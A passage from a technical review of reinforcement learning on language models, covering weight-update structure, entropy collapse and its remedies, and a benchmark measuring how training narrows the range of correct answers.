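This makes their results outside mathematics harder to interpret. After a single truncation at the end of training, Qwen2.5-7B-R1's scores fell from 78.2 to 74.6 on instruction following, from 74.3 to 71.2 on general knowledge and from 77.4 to 73.2 on safety. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the model from which that run started, scored 78.7, 74.6 and 78.3 with no update. Most of the other models also scored lower after truncation. Ye and colleagues infer that the discarded part maintains these abilities, but the enlarged rank-one part may simply do damage that the full change doesn't.

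LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original matrices and trains a small low-rank addition to each one, so the update is low-rank from the start and needs no rescaling afterwards. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 report from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that LoRA can match full reinforcement learning even at rank one. This is better evidence that a few directions are enough, though they may differ from those that full training would have taken.

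### Away from the leading directions

The same decomposition applies to the original matrix $W_0$. Its strongest pieces give the *principal directions*, which carry most of what the matrix does. To measure how far training turns them, put the top $k$ output directions before training in the columns of $U_0$ and those after it in $U_+$. The *principal angles* $\theta_i$ between the two sets satisfy

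$$\cos\theta_i=\sigma_i\big(U_0^{\top}U_+\big)$$

where $\sigma_i$ again means the $i$-th singular value. Zero angles mean that the top directions still span the same space. Zhu and colleagues found small angles and nearly identical spectra after reinforcement learning, and much larger changes after supervised fine-tuning. The difference held for two 14-billion-parameter models with similar mathematics scores.

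Their explanation starts from the premise that each on-policy update changes the policy only slightly. For a weight change $\Delta$, the KL divergence between the new and old policies is about $\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$, where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the probabilities are to movement in each direction. If one direction has a sensitivity of 100 and another has 1, the same KL divergence allows ten times as much movement along the second. Zhu and colleagues propose that a pretrained model is most sensitive along its principal directions, so updates move the weights along other directions. Rounding then hides the smallest movements, which makes the update look sparse.

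The argument has gaps. A limit on the size of a step doesn't determine its direction. Measuring sensitivity directly took too much computation, so the paper relied on earlier work linking it to *principal weights*, the entries that are largest in a low-rank reconstruction of $W_0$. Smaller updates also tend to rotate the principal directions less, whatever direction the updates take, so small angles could just reflect small updates.

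Counting changed entries doesn't settle the question either. Reinforcement learning visibly altered fewer principal weights and more small weights than chance would predict, but rounding also lowers the first count and raises the second. In another test, Zhu and colleagues rotated or reordered parts of two layers without altering what the network computed. In those layers, the overlap between the weights that changed and those that changed in an unmodified run fell to chance, so the pattern depends on how the weights are arranged. The test doesn't separate sensitivity from rounding, because the rotation also changes which weights are small.

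Freezing some of the weights is a more direct test because it shows the effect on performance. Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model while allowing only selected weights in its linear layers to change, and averaged the scores over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Weights free to change | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.44 | 58.59 |
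| Principal only | 50% | 53.82 | 55.44 |
| Non-principal only | 50% | 55.40 | 56.90 |
| Small only | 58.59% | 56.69 | 57.77 |
| Non-principal or small | 74.02% | 56.24 | 58.37 |
| Random | 74.02% | 55.34 | 56.89 |

Training only the principal weights did worst, trailing the other half of the weights by about 1.5 points after both 320 and 500 steps. The choice suggested by the theory (non-principal or small weights) beat a random choice of the same size by 0.9 points after 320 steps and 1.5 after 500. Nearly all of the 500-step gap comes from AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, so it needs repeat runs. The results favour the theory, but they also show that training only the principal weights still works quite well.

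Zhu and colleagues also tested PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts from the principal directions. It gave no clear gain over ordinary LoRA, and at higher learning rates it often collapsed early while LoRA remained more stable. These results fit their account, but PiSSA also starts with different adapter values, so the same learning rate may produce a larger effective step.

### A nearly straight path

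Checkpoints saved during a run can show whether the weights keep moving in the same direction. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's value against the training step and reported $R^2$, the share of the weight's variation that the line accounts for. On a DeepScaleR run, over 70% of weights had an $R^2$ above 0.7. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model gave $R^2$ values around 0.4.

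An $R^2$ of 0.7 is weaker evidence of a linear trend here than it would be for independent measurements. Fitting a line to a random walk against time gives an $R^2$ of about 0.44 on average, because each value starts from the last one. The supervised weights therefore followed paths about as straight as a random walk, and the reinforcement learning weights followed clearly straighter ones.

The outputs behaved similarly when Wang and colleagues gave every checkpoint the same reasoning texts and recorded each token's log probability. Most values of $R^2$ were again near 0.8. Tokens such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely. The pattern held across 13 settings, which covered several algorithms and models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

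They attribute the straightness to noise. The reward for the final answer pushes every token in a response the same way, whether or not the token helped. Much of each update is therefore noise that cancels over many steps, while the average push from successful responses accumulates. Their proof assumes that training stays close enough to the starting weights for the tangent kernel to remain roughly fixed. As a test, they added noise to supervised fine-tuning, and the median $R^2$ rose from 0.43 to 0.58, but it fell again with still more noise. In this test, noise straightened the path but accounted for only part of the difference.

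If the path is straight, two checkpoints should predict a third:

$$W_{t'}=W_{t_0}+\beta\,(W_{t_1}-W_{t_0}),\qquad \beta=\frac{t'-t_0}{t_1-t_0}$$

Wang and colleagues extrapolated from the checkpoints at steps 0 and 300. Accuracy on AIME 2024 improved up to a predicted step of about 900 ($\beta=3$) and then declined. They attribute the decline to errors in the estimated slope, which grow in proportion to $\beta$.

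Alternating real training with extrapolation worked better. Cycles of 20 real steps and 100 extrapolated ones reached an accuracy of 0.38 after 180 real steps, whereas ordinary training needed 1,100, hence the paper's claim of a 6.1-fold speed-up. To reach 0.40, Wang and colleagues used cycles of 100 real steps and 100 extrapolated ones, and the speed-up fell to 1.6-fold. When both methods had 1,200 real steps, the average score over three mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark was 0.468 with extrapolation and 0.459 without.

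Extrapolating the logits instead of the weights requires running both checkpoints for every token, but it raised the average score from 0.448 to 0.467. That was higher than the score of the checkpoints from continued training, whose performance had begun to deteriorate. Reward doesn't necessarily change linearly when the weights and log probabilities do, so it has to be modeled separately.

### Separate runs take separate directions

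*Model merging* combines two trained models by doing arithmetic on their weights, for example by averaging them. It works best when the changes training made to each model's weights are compatible. Wu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between these changes in pairs of reinforcement learning models that shared a starting point. The similarity was close to zero in nearly every layer for one pair with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, so the changes were nearly orthogonal (at right angles).

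Unrelated vectors with millions of entries are almost always nearly orthogonal, so the result means the runs shared no strong direction, even though both runs in each pair trained on mathematics. Wu and colleagues believe that supervised models, by contrast, converge on shared directions, but they measured cosines only for reinforcement learning pairs.

Two nearly orthogonal updates can still change many of the same weights, since two runs can move the same weight in opposite directions. In the 7-billion-parameter pair, 11.5% of the weights changed in both runs, and about half of those moved in opposite directions, as you would expect by chance. But DeepScaleR and DeepCoder moved about nine in ten of the weights they both changed in the same direction, so updates from different runs are evidently not always nearly orthogonal.

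The two 7-billion-parameter models scored 87.3% and 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Averaging their weights produced a model that scored 82.4%, below the starting model's 86.0%. If averaging had only halved the benefit of each run, the merged model should still have beaten the starting model, so the changes from the two runs seem to interfere with each other. Averaging two supervised models raised their scores from 86.8% and 86.2% to 94.2%, but a smaller supervised pair got worse on MATH, a harder benchmark, when merged.

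The evaluation by Wu and colleagues may also be unreliable. They report 52.8% on MATH for DeepScaleR, while Wang and colleagues report 88% on a 500-problem subset of MATH for a checkpoint of the same training recipe. A gap that large suggests that the first evaluation cut off or misread many long answers, which could also explain some of the apparent damage from merging.

Ye and colleagues trained a rank-one LoRA addition on the same kind of task as a full run and compared it with the leading component of the full run's weight change. The cosine similarity between the two was near zero. Different directions in weight space can evidently produce similar gains, so a healthy run's direction is a poor standard for judging the next one.

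### What the measurements offer someone monitoring a run

These measurements need no new rollouts, so logging them takes little extra compute. But most of them look much the same in good and bad runs. Sparsity falls during normal training. In the PRIME run that Mukherjee and colleagues tracked, it declined slowly and levelled off around 80%. In the PPO runs that Wu and colleagues followed, at 1 and 4 billion parameters, it fell gradually while accuracy fluctuated. Rank is close to its maximum almost everywhere.

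Weights can move in a fairly straight line even when training is going badly. When Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate to $10^{-5}$, training became less stable and accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped by roughly 30%, but $R^2$ stayed above 0.7.

Rotation of the principal directions is the most plausible warning sign, given how PiSSA behaved, but Zhu and colleagues did not check whether the rotation increases before a collapse. None of these five papers tests whether a measurement of the weights predicts failure.

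The measurements are more useful for comparing runs that share a starting model, learning rate and number of steps. If one run changes far more weights than earlier runs did, the first possible causes to check are a wrong learning-rate setting and training data far from the policy's own output. If a run changes no weights, the updates may not be reaching the saved model. Both checks are best done on the float32 weights, if the training software keeps them, with the total size of the change recorded as well as the number of weights that moved.

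## Tracking and steering entropy

The policy's entropy varies more between runs than most measurements of the weights do, and it often loses most of its starting value within the first few hundred updates. Many researchers think this decline limits what a model can learn, because a policy that nearly always picks the same tokens stops trying new solutions. But entropy also declines when a policy learns to avoid mistakes, so a decline does not necessarily indicate a problem.

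### The covariance rule

Whether an update raises or lowers entropy depends on which logits it moves. Suppose an update changes each logit $z_i$ by a small amount $\Delta z_i$. The softmax then changes each probability by about

$$\Delta p_i\approx p_i\,(\Delta z_i-\overline{\Delta z}),\qquad \overline{\Delta z}=\sum_j p_j\,\Delta z_j$$

The derivative of the entropy $H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$ with respect to $p_i$ is $-(1+\log p_i)$. Because the changes in probability sum to zero, the 1 drops out, which leaves

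$$\Delta H\approx-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\,(\Delta z_i-\overline{\Delta z})=-\mathrm{Cov}_{i\sim p}\big(\log p_i,\ \Delta z_i\big)$$

Entropy falls when an update raises the logits of options that are already likely or lowers those of unlikely ones. It rises when the update does the reverse.

In the earlier three-answer example, the entropy before the update is 1.030, the average log probability is −1.030 and the average logit change is +0.036.

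| Answer | Probability | Log probability, relative to average | Logit change, relative to average | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.5 | +0.337 | +0.064 | +0.011 |
| B (right) | 0.3 | −0.174 | +0.024 | −0.001 |
| C (wrong) | 0.2 | −0.580 | −0.196 | +0.023 |

The products add up to 0.032, so the rule predicts a change of −0.032. The exact change is −0.035, and the difference comes from second-order terms the rule leaves out. About 70% of the predicted fall comes from C, the wrong answer, becoming rarer.

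Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give the version for a single sampled token $k$:

$$\Delta H\approx-\alpha\Big(S_k-\sum_i p_iS_i\Big),\qquad S_i=p_i\,(\log p_i+H)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate times the importance ratio times the advantage. The score $S_i$ is positive when $p_i$ is above $e^{-H}$, which is 0.357 in the example. Only A is above that level. With a step size of 1, one sample of A lowers entropy by 0.025, one of B raises it by 0.020, and one of C lowers it by 0.129. The average of these changes, weighted by how often the policy samples each answer, is again −0.032.

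Wang and colleagues also prove that the bracketed term averages to zero over the policy's own samples. Entropy therefore falls on average only if advantages are higher for likely tokens than for unlikely ones.

The rule holds up well in full-sized models. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) computed the covariance over the whole vocabulary for 44 pairs of successive checkpoints. The rule correctly predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of them, with a median error of 12.7% in its size. These results show that the first-order approximation is accurate, but they don't explain why the logits moved as they did.

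### A law linking entropy to accuracy

The best-known evidence that falling entropy limits learning comes from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code. They used GRPO, RLOO, PRIME and REINFORCE++, by default without a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, these shares had risen to 94% and 93%.

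Within each run, a simple curve related validation accuracy $R$ to entropy:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. When entropy reaches zero, $e^H$ is 1, so the curve implies an accuracy ceiling of $b-a$. For example, if $a=0.2$ and $b=0.65$, accuracy is 0.32 at an entropy of 0.5 and 0.43 at an entropy of 0.1, and it can't exceed 0.45.

Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of runs with the Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict the next 200. The average error was 0.9 percentage points on mathematics and 1.2 on code. On Qwen2.5-7B, the fitted curve was about the same for GRPO, RLOO and PRIME.

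A good fit doesn't show that the policy gains accuracy by losing entropy. Accuracy and entropy both change quickly at first and then level off, and a curve with two free constants will fit many such pairs. Rising accuracy could also cause entropy to fall. Yu and colleagues found that failed responses had higher token entropy than successful ones in all 12 trained models they compared, even when both kinds answered the same questions, although for two of the models the same-question difference was within the margin of error. Suppose successful responses have an entropy of 0.2 and failed ones 0.4. If accuracy rises from 40% to 80%, average entropy falls from 0.32 to 0.24, although neither kind of response has become less varied.

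Experiments that control entropy directly are a better test, and they provide evidence against a fixed trade-off between entropy and accuracy. Cui and colleagues tested a method that kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary GRPO did and also achieved better accuracy. This could not happen if accuracy and entropy followed a single curve with fixed constants. They report no relation between accuracy and the entropy level they imposed. Jin and colleagues held the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B near its starting value, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising until it exceeded that of the run whose entropy had collapsed.

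The ceiling therefore describes what a particular recipe will reach if nobody changes it. Cui and colleagues note that other groups have seen different entropy patterns with other models or with off-policy data, so even this may not always hold. When Jin and colleagues trained on mathematics, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy was between −0.15 and +0.42 on five mathematics benchmarks, −0.89 on LiveCodeBench (coding), and +0.63 on IF-Eval (instruction following).

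### Which updates drive the fall

Cui and colleagues attribute the fall in entropy to a small number of tokens with very high covariance. They first tracked covariance for whole responses during on-policy GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B. It was large while entropy was falling fast, then settled at a lower level, staying positive throughout. It was higher on easy prompts, where the model's confident answers are more often right.

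They then scored each token by subtracting the batch averages from its log probability and its advantage, and multiplying the two differences. At the first training step, the top 0.2% of tokens had a mean score of 3.1, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

The top tokens probably matter because the total is so close to zero. The top half of all tokens contribute 0.076 per token in the batch, and the bottom half cancel nearly all of it. The top 0.2% contribute 0.002 × 3.112, or about 0.006. That is only about 8% of the top half's contribution, but it is twice the overall mean, so removing these tokens would reverse the sign of the total. The score also follows the natural-gradient version of the rule, which omits a factor of $p_i$ and so gives rare tokens more weight than ordinary training does.

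Jin and colleagues attribute entropy collapse to tokens with positive advantages, based on a derivation and experiments. Their explanation works when the policy mostly samples tokens that already have high probability, since rewarding those tokens concentrates the distribution and penalizing them spreads it out. But it can't hold in general. In the three-answer example, samples of the penalized answer C account for 80% of the expected fall in entropy, because C is the rarest answer. In one of their own experiments, entropy also collapsed further than in any of their other clipping tests when they let penalized tokens lose more probability before clipping took effect. The change in entropy depends on how the advantage lines up with the token's probability, not just on the advantage's sign.

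In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimate how each sampled token changes entropy and add up the increases and decreases separately. They call the balance between the two sums *entropy flow*. In GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the decreases clearly outweighed the increases for the first 50 steps, while entropy fell from about 0.25 towards zero. After that, the two sums nearly matched.

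This describes the fall in entropy more than it explains it, since entropy has to fall when the decreases are larger. The estimate, which weights each sampled token by $(1-p)^2$, is also rough. On the three-answer example, it gives a change of −0.063, nearly twice the true change.

### Clipping changes entropy too

Clipping affects entropy even when the rewards carry no information. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* by giving responses random rewards. Random rewards have no average effect on entropy without clipping. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2 on the importance ratio, entropy fell steadily in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and also fell in Llama and Olmo models.

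Clipping affects entropy because language models are usually almost certain of the next token. When Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school mathematics, one token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. A token with a probability above 0.83 can never reach the upper limit, a ratio of 1.2 between its new and old probabilities, because its new probability would have to exceed 1. The upper limit therefore stops only less likely tokens from gaining more probability, and those gains would mostly have raised entropy. The lower limit stops penalized tokens from losing more probability. Most of the tokens that reach this limit are also unlikely, so it helps keep them available. Clipping had no such effect in a model with random initial weights, which gives all tokens similar probabilities.

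Park and colleagues measured the two effects under the optimizer used in practice. They made one update to Qwen2.5-3B with real rewards, copied the complete training state, and then ran the second update from that state four times: with no clipping, with each limit alone, and with both. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 and the lower limit raised it by 0.0005 to 0.0006, so symmetric clipping lowers entropy overall.

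The clipping tests by Jin and colleagues support this. Raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 stopped entropy from collapsing and made it rise during training. Lowering the lower limit to 0.72 made the collapse worse, while raising that limit to 0.88 made the collapse milder. Entropy was also higher with both limits removed than with the default limits.

Clipping is only one cause of entropy collapse. Xu and colleagues ran GRPO with a single update per batch, so that clipping never acted, and entropy collapsed almost identically. When Park and colleagues removed the upper clipping limit in experiments with real rewards, entropy fell more slowly but still fell. Rewarding correct answers lowers entropy when the policy already gives them fairly high probability, and the upper limit lowers it further.

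The number of updates per batch and the choice of training data also affect how fast entropy falls. Jin and colleagues varied the number of updates per batch from one to four. Extra updates made entropy fall faster under the default limits and rise faster under the raised upper limit. The extra updates increased the reward on the training set, but average accuracy on the mathematics tests improved by less than one percentage point. Smaller and less varied training sets led to lower entropy, yet a model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on 17,000.

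### Methods for keeping entropy up

Xu and colleagues compared the main remedies on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks and pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 sampled answers is correct, on AIME 2024. They developed the last method, on-policy entropy flow optimization (OPEFO), themselves.

| Method | What it changes | Average accuracy (%) | Pass@32 (%) |
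|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Baseline with eight updates per batch | 45.5 | 59.8 |
| Strictly on-policy GRPO | One update per batch | 50.1 | 61.3 |
| Entropy bonus | Adds entropy to the objective | 47.8 | 50.1 |
| Raised upper clip | Moves the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 | 49.8 | 57.7 |
| Clip-Cov | Drops the gradient of a few high-covariance tokens | 50.7 | 59.0 |
| KL-Cov | Penalizes large changes to the highest-covariance tokens | 50.5 | 60.1 |
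| OPEFO | Rescales updates so that increases and decreases in entropy cancel | 52.4 | 62.4 |

Strictly on-policy GRPO has no entropy control and its entropy collapsed, but it still scored 4.6 points above the baseline and beat both the entropy bonus and the raised clip. Its learning rate was 2.8 times higher, so the gain may not come entirely from fresher data. Xu and colleagues also chose each run's checkpoint by its average score on these same benchmarks, which inflates every method's score.

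**Entropy bonus.** The simplest remedy adds $\alpha H$ to the objective, but the coefficient $\alpha$ is hard to choose well. Cui and colleagues found that 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A value of 0.005 kept entropy stable but gave no better accuracy than other baselines. In the run by Xu and colleagues, a coefficient of 0.01 worked for about 400 steps before entropy and response length both rose sharply. The bonus raises the probability of unlikely tokens whether or not they make sense in context, which may explain why the extra variety didn't improve pass@32.

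An adaptive coefficient is safer. Jin and colleagues measured entropy on 1,000 training prompts before the run and used the result as a floor. When entropy was below the floor, the software applied the bonus and raised the coefficient slightly at each step; when entropy was above it, the software switched the bonus off and lowered the coefficient. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and stayed near the floor. This run overtook the collapsed one on AIME 2024.

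*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a capped entropy term to each token's advantage. No gradient flows through the term, so it strengthens the update on uncertain tokens without directly rewarding uncertainty.

**KL penalty.** A penalty on distance from the reference policy also stabilizes entropy, but in the tests by Cui and colleagues it lowered accuracy.

Raising the upper clipping limit to 1.28 requires changing only one setting, and DAPO, a 2025 training recipe, made it popular. Cui and colleagues saw early gains from it, followed by instability and declining accuracy. Xu and colleagues saw entropy oscillate. Park and colleagues removed the upper limit entirely on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Over three runs, average pass@32 was 58.5%, compared with 53.5% under symmetric clipping, while average accuracy was nearly the same (38.2% without the upper limit and 38.0% with symmetric clipping).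 Removing the lower limit instead reduced both measures.

Cui and colleagues designed **Clip-Cov** and **KL-Cov** to act only on tokens with high covariance scores. Clip-Cov randomly selects 0.02% of the batch from tokens that score between 1 and 5 and removes their gradient. KL-Cov takes the highest-scoring tokens, 0.2% of the batch for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% for a 32-billion-parameter one, and penalizes their divergence from the policy that sampled them. Both methods preserve far more entropy than ordinary GRPO, and KL-Cov gives the steadier entropy curve.

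On Qwen2.5-7B, the unweighted average over seven mathematics benchmarks was 39.1% for GRPO, 39.8% with the raised clip, 41.7% with Clip-Cov and 41.1% with KL-Cov. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the averages were 45.2%, 46.5%, 50.6% and 51.6%, in the same order. Cui and colleagues suggest that the larger model gains more because it has more unused ability from pretraining. verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of the open-source training library's documentation, includes scripts for Clip-Cov and KL-Cov.

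Wang and colleagues propose a related filter based on their score $S$. It drops the gradient of any token whose score is too many standard deviations from the batch average, so it can remove extreme pushes in either direction.

**Entropy-flow rebalancing.** OPEFO multiplies every update that raises entropy by $1+\lambda$ and every update that lowers it by $1-\lambda$. It sets $\lambda$ afresh for each batch so that the estimated total change is zero:

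$$\lambda=\frac{D-U}{D+U}$$

where $D$ is the total size of the estimated decreases and $U$ that of the increases. If the decreases add up to 6 and the increases to 4, $\lambda$ is 0.2. The decreases then shrink to 4.8 and the increases grow to 4.8.

OPEFO makes one update per batch, so strictly on-policy GRPO is the fair comparison. OPEFO gains 2.3 points over it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 1.8 on Qwen3-4B-Base, and entropy stayed smooth throughout the run. However, $\lambda$ averaged only about 0.001 over training, which is hard to reconcile with the severe imbalance that the method is meant to correct. A constant $\lambda$ of 0.001 gave 49.8%, slightly below strictly on-policy GRPO. If the method works for the stated reason, the benefit must come from the batches where $\lambda$ is far from its average. Repeat runs would show whether the gain is real.

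### Good accuracy at near-zero entropy

If low entropy stopped models from improving, a run that lost its entropy early should end with poor accuracy. Yu and colleagues compared six training methods on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, using the same 8,000 problems and otherwise matched settings. One method, GTPO, limits the growth in entropy that comes from penalizing confident responses, and entropy under GTPO was close to zero a quarter of the way through training.

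GTPO still scored 61.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, with the smaller model and 71.0% with the larger. GRPO scored 63.8% and 71.8%, and the untrained models scored 48.6% and 36.0%. All of these scores were measured by taking the most likely token at every position, which is how a low-entropy policy behaves anyway.

GTPO did worse when the models had many attempts. Its pass@64 was 85.6% and 89.6% at the two model sizes, compared with 93.0% for GRPO at both sizes and 92.8% and 94.8% for the untrained models. GTPO's correct answers were also the least diverse. Near-zero entropy thus did little harm to the models' best single answer but reduced the number of problems they could solve by repeated sampling.

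Controlling entropy also failed to protect one run. The larger model trained with Clip-Cov scored 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000, and it never recovered. The main results table gives 72.8% for the step-3,600 checkpoint, a discrepancy that the paper doesn't explain. The model's responses had started running to the length limit, and the share that put a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. During the collapse, nearly every response was wrong, and most updates contained no reward differences within a group and no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on, so neither the reward nor the entropy control could correct the policy.

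Yu and colleagues ran each method only once and trained LoRA adapters instead of the full weights, so the failure may be weak evidence of how often Clip-Cov collapses. Clip-Cov succeeded on the smaller model, where it had the highest average accuracy and one of the lowest final entropies. The rankings are also noisy. Three of the five benchmarks in that average have only 30 or 40 problems, so one more correct answer raises a model's score on one of them by about three points. The GTPO result is more convincing because it appeared at both model sizes and on a larger benchmark.

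### When to intervene

A fall in entropy alone isn't a good reason to change a run. If accuracy on held-out problems is rising and pass@k isn't falling, much of the fall in entropy probably comes from the policy making fewer mistakes. In that case, forcing entropy back up could preserve mistakes that training would otherwise remove. High entropy doesn't prove that training is going well either, since a policy can vary its wording while answering every prompt from the same template.

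The case for intervening is much stronger when accuracy has levelled off, entropy is near zero, and pass@k has dropped below the starting model's. A narrower policy may be acceptable if the model will give one answer per question, but the lost variety matters more if people will sample many answers and pick the best, or train the model further. Low entropy can also make a model's probabilities less reliable. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO narrowed the gap in log probability between right and wrong answers, and that reducing entropy further worsened overconfidence.

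Reducing the number of updates per batch is a sensible first step. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, strictly on-policy training gained nearly as much accuracy as Clip-Cov and KL-Cov and took no longer per batch. If the run still needs several updates per batch, raising the upper clipping limit is the simplest way to slow the fall in entropy. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov offer finer control but add settings to tune. An entropy bonus with a fixed coefficient is the riskiest choice, though an adaptive coefficient avoids the worst of the risk.

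Any of these changes can overshoot, so it is important to monitor response length and accuracy afterward as closely as entropy. If entropy and length rise together while accuracy stalls, the control is too strong, and returning to an earlier checkpoint with a weaker setting is better than waiting. If nearly every response to a prompt earns the same reward, adjusting entropy is unlikely to help until the prompts or the reward are changed to give the policy a learning signal.

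## Testing whether training has narrowed the range of correct answers

A graph-colouring puzzle may have six valid colourings, but a policy that always gives the same one still gets full marks. Accuracy and pass@k don't measure which correct answer the policy gives. If a policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $P$, its pass@k is $1-(1-P)^k$, which doesn't depend on how $P$ is split among the correct answers.

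Token entropy is a poor substitute because the choice of solution accounts for a tiny part of the randomness in a response. Suppose a policy initially splits its correct answers evenly between two solutions, and after training gives one of them 95% of the time. The entropy of that choice falls by 0.49 nats. Averaged over a 500-token response, that is a drop of about 0.001 nats per token, too small to notice on a dashboard.

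Entropy can also fall when the variety of correct answers hasn't changed, because wrong responses usually have higher entropy than right ones and become rarer as accuracy improves.

### Comparing pairs of correct answers

Counting the distinct correct solutions in a set of samples is an obvious alternative, but the count rises with accuracy too. d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore measure *pairwise correct-mode diversity* (PCMD), the chance that two correct responses to the same prompt use different solutions, or *modes*:

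$$\mathrm{PCMD}=1-\sum_c q_c^2$$

where $q_c$ is the share of correct responses that use solution $c$. Shares of 0.5 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.50, and shares of 0.95 and 0.05 give 1 − 0.9025 − 0.0025 = 0.095. The table shows a policy that becomes much more accurate while its answers narrow.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10% | 80% |
| Split between two correct solutions | 50/50 | 95/5 |
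| Pass@8 | 57% | nearly 100% |
| Average number of distinct correct solutions in 8 samples | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| PCMD | 0.50 | 0.095 |

Only the last measure shows the loss of variety. Ecologists use the same formula to measure species diversity. Computing $1/(1-\mathrm{PCMD})$ converts the measure into an effective number of solutions, which falls from 2 before training to 1.1 after.

With few samples, squaring the observed shares gives too low a value, because it counts each response as a match with itself. The unbiased estimate uses pairs of different responses:

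$$\widehat{\mathrm{PCMD}}=1-\frac{\sum_m n_m(n_m-1)}{n_+(n_+-1)}$$

where $n_m$ is the number of correct responses with solution $m$ and $n_+$ is the total number of correct responses. If six responses are correct and they split 4, 1 and 1, the estimate is 1 − 12/30 = 0.60, whereas squaring the shares gives 0.50.

The range of correct answers can't be estimated for a prompt with fewer than two correct responses. The set of prompts included in the average therefore changes as accuracy changes. A fair comparison before and after training uses only prompts with at least two correct responses at both times.

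### Results from ModeBench

PCMD needs a rule for deciding when two answers count as different. ModeBench, the benchmark that d'Aliberti and colleagues built, has five tasks in which the checking program also identifies the solution:

- In graph colouring, each valid colouring is a separate solution.
- Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number. Swapping the order of terms in a sum or product doesn't count as a new solution.
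- In the Python task, the model writes a one-line function that returns a factor of each of four numbers, and each list of returned factors is a solution.
- MathIR asks for a sequence of operations that solves a linear equation. Two sequences differ if they pass through different intermediate equations.
- PantryPlan asks for a set of ingredients that meets nutritional limits.

Each task has 384 training problems and 128 test problems at each difficulty level. The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, Falcon3-1B and Qwen2.5-3B for eight passes over the easiest level, with 16 responses per prompt and five random seeds. They compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and MaxRL, which divides by the group's success rate instead and so gives more weight to successes when they are rare.

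d'Aliberti and colleagues found that diversity fell in 14 of 15 comparisons for Qwen2.5-3B, which covered the three algorithms on each of the five tasks. The largest change was in the Python task. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way, and after Dr. GRPO it did so on as few as 22. Under GRPO and Dr. GRPO, the number of extra solutions beyond the first in eight samples fell by 98% to 99% for the smallest of the three models and by 42% to 72% for the two larger ones.

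In a second evaluation with 64 new samples per prompt, d'Aliberti and colleagues compared only prompts that had enough correct responses in both conditions. Dr. GRPO still reduced diversity on graph colouring and PantryPlan for all three models and every seed, so a change in which prompts qualified for the average doesn't explain the first result.

The size of the fall in the smallest model is a less reliable guide to other runs. Each update used a single prompt, and under Dr. GRPO the share of groups with both right and wrong responses ranged from 36% in MathIR to 1.5% in the Python task. All five Python runs ended up producing one identical string per prompt, which is a broader failure than losing alternative solutions. The prompts also included an instruction to answer without explanation, so the results don't show how varied a model's written reasoning would be.

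Measured diversity also depends on the rule for telling solutions apart. In one Python test at the second difficulty level, a remedy for mode collapse added 0.43 distinct solutions per prompt. The gain shrank to 0.08 when d'Aliberti and colleagues counted a factor and its partner (2 and 9 for 18) as the same answer.

### Frontier models and larger samples

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven commercially hosted models, taking eight responses to each prompt at the first three difficulty levels. Average PCMD ranged from 0.142 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.320 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, or about 1.2 to 1.5 effective solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered every graph-colouring prompt at the third level correctly in all eight attempts. Yet 95.1% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt gave the same colouring, against about 19% for a model that chose evenly among the valid ones.

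These tests didn't measure the models before reinforcement learning, so they can't show that it caused the concentration. The results also depend on the test settings. Turning off explicit reasoning raised PCMD from 0.154 to 0.364 for Grok 4.3 but lowered it from 0.226 to 0.145 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On MathIR, removing a hint about the order of operations made answers more varied for two of the three models tested.

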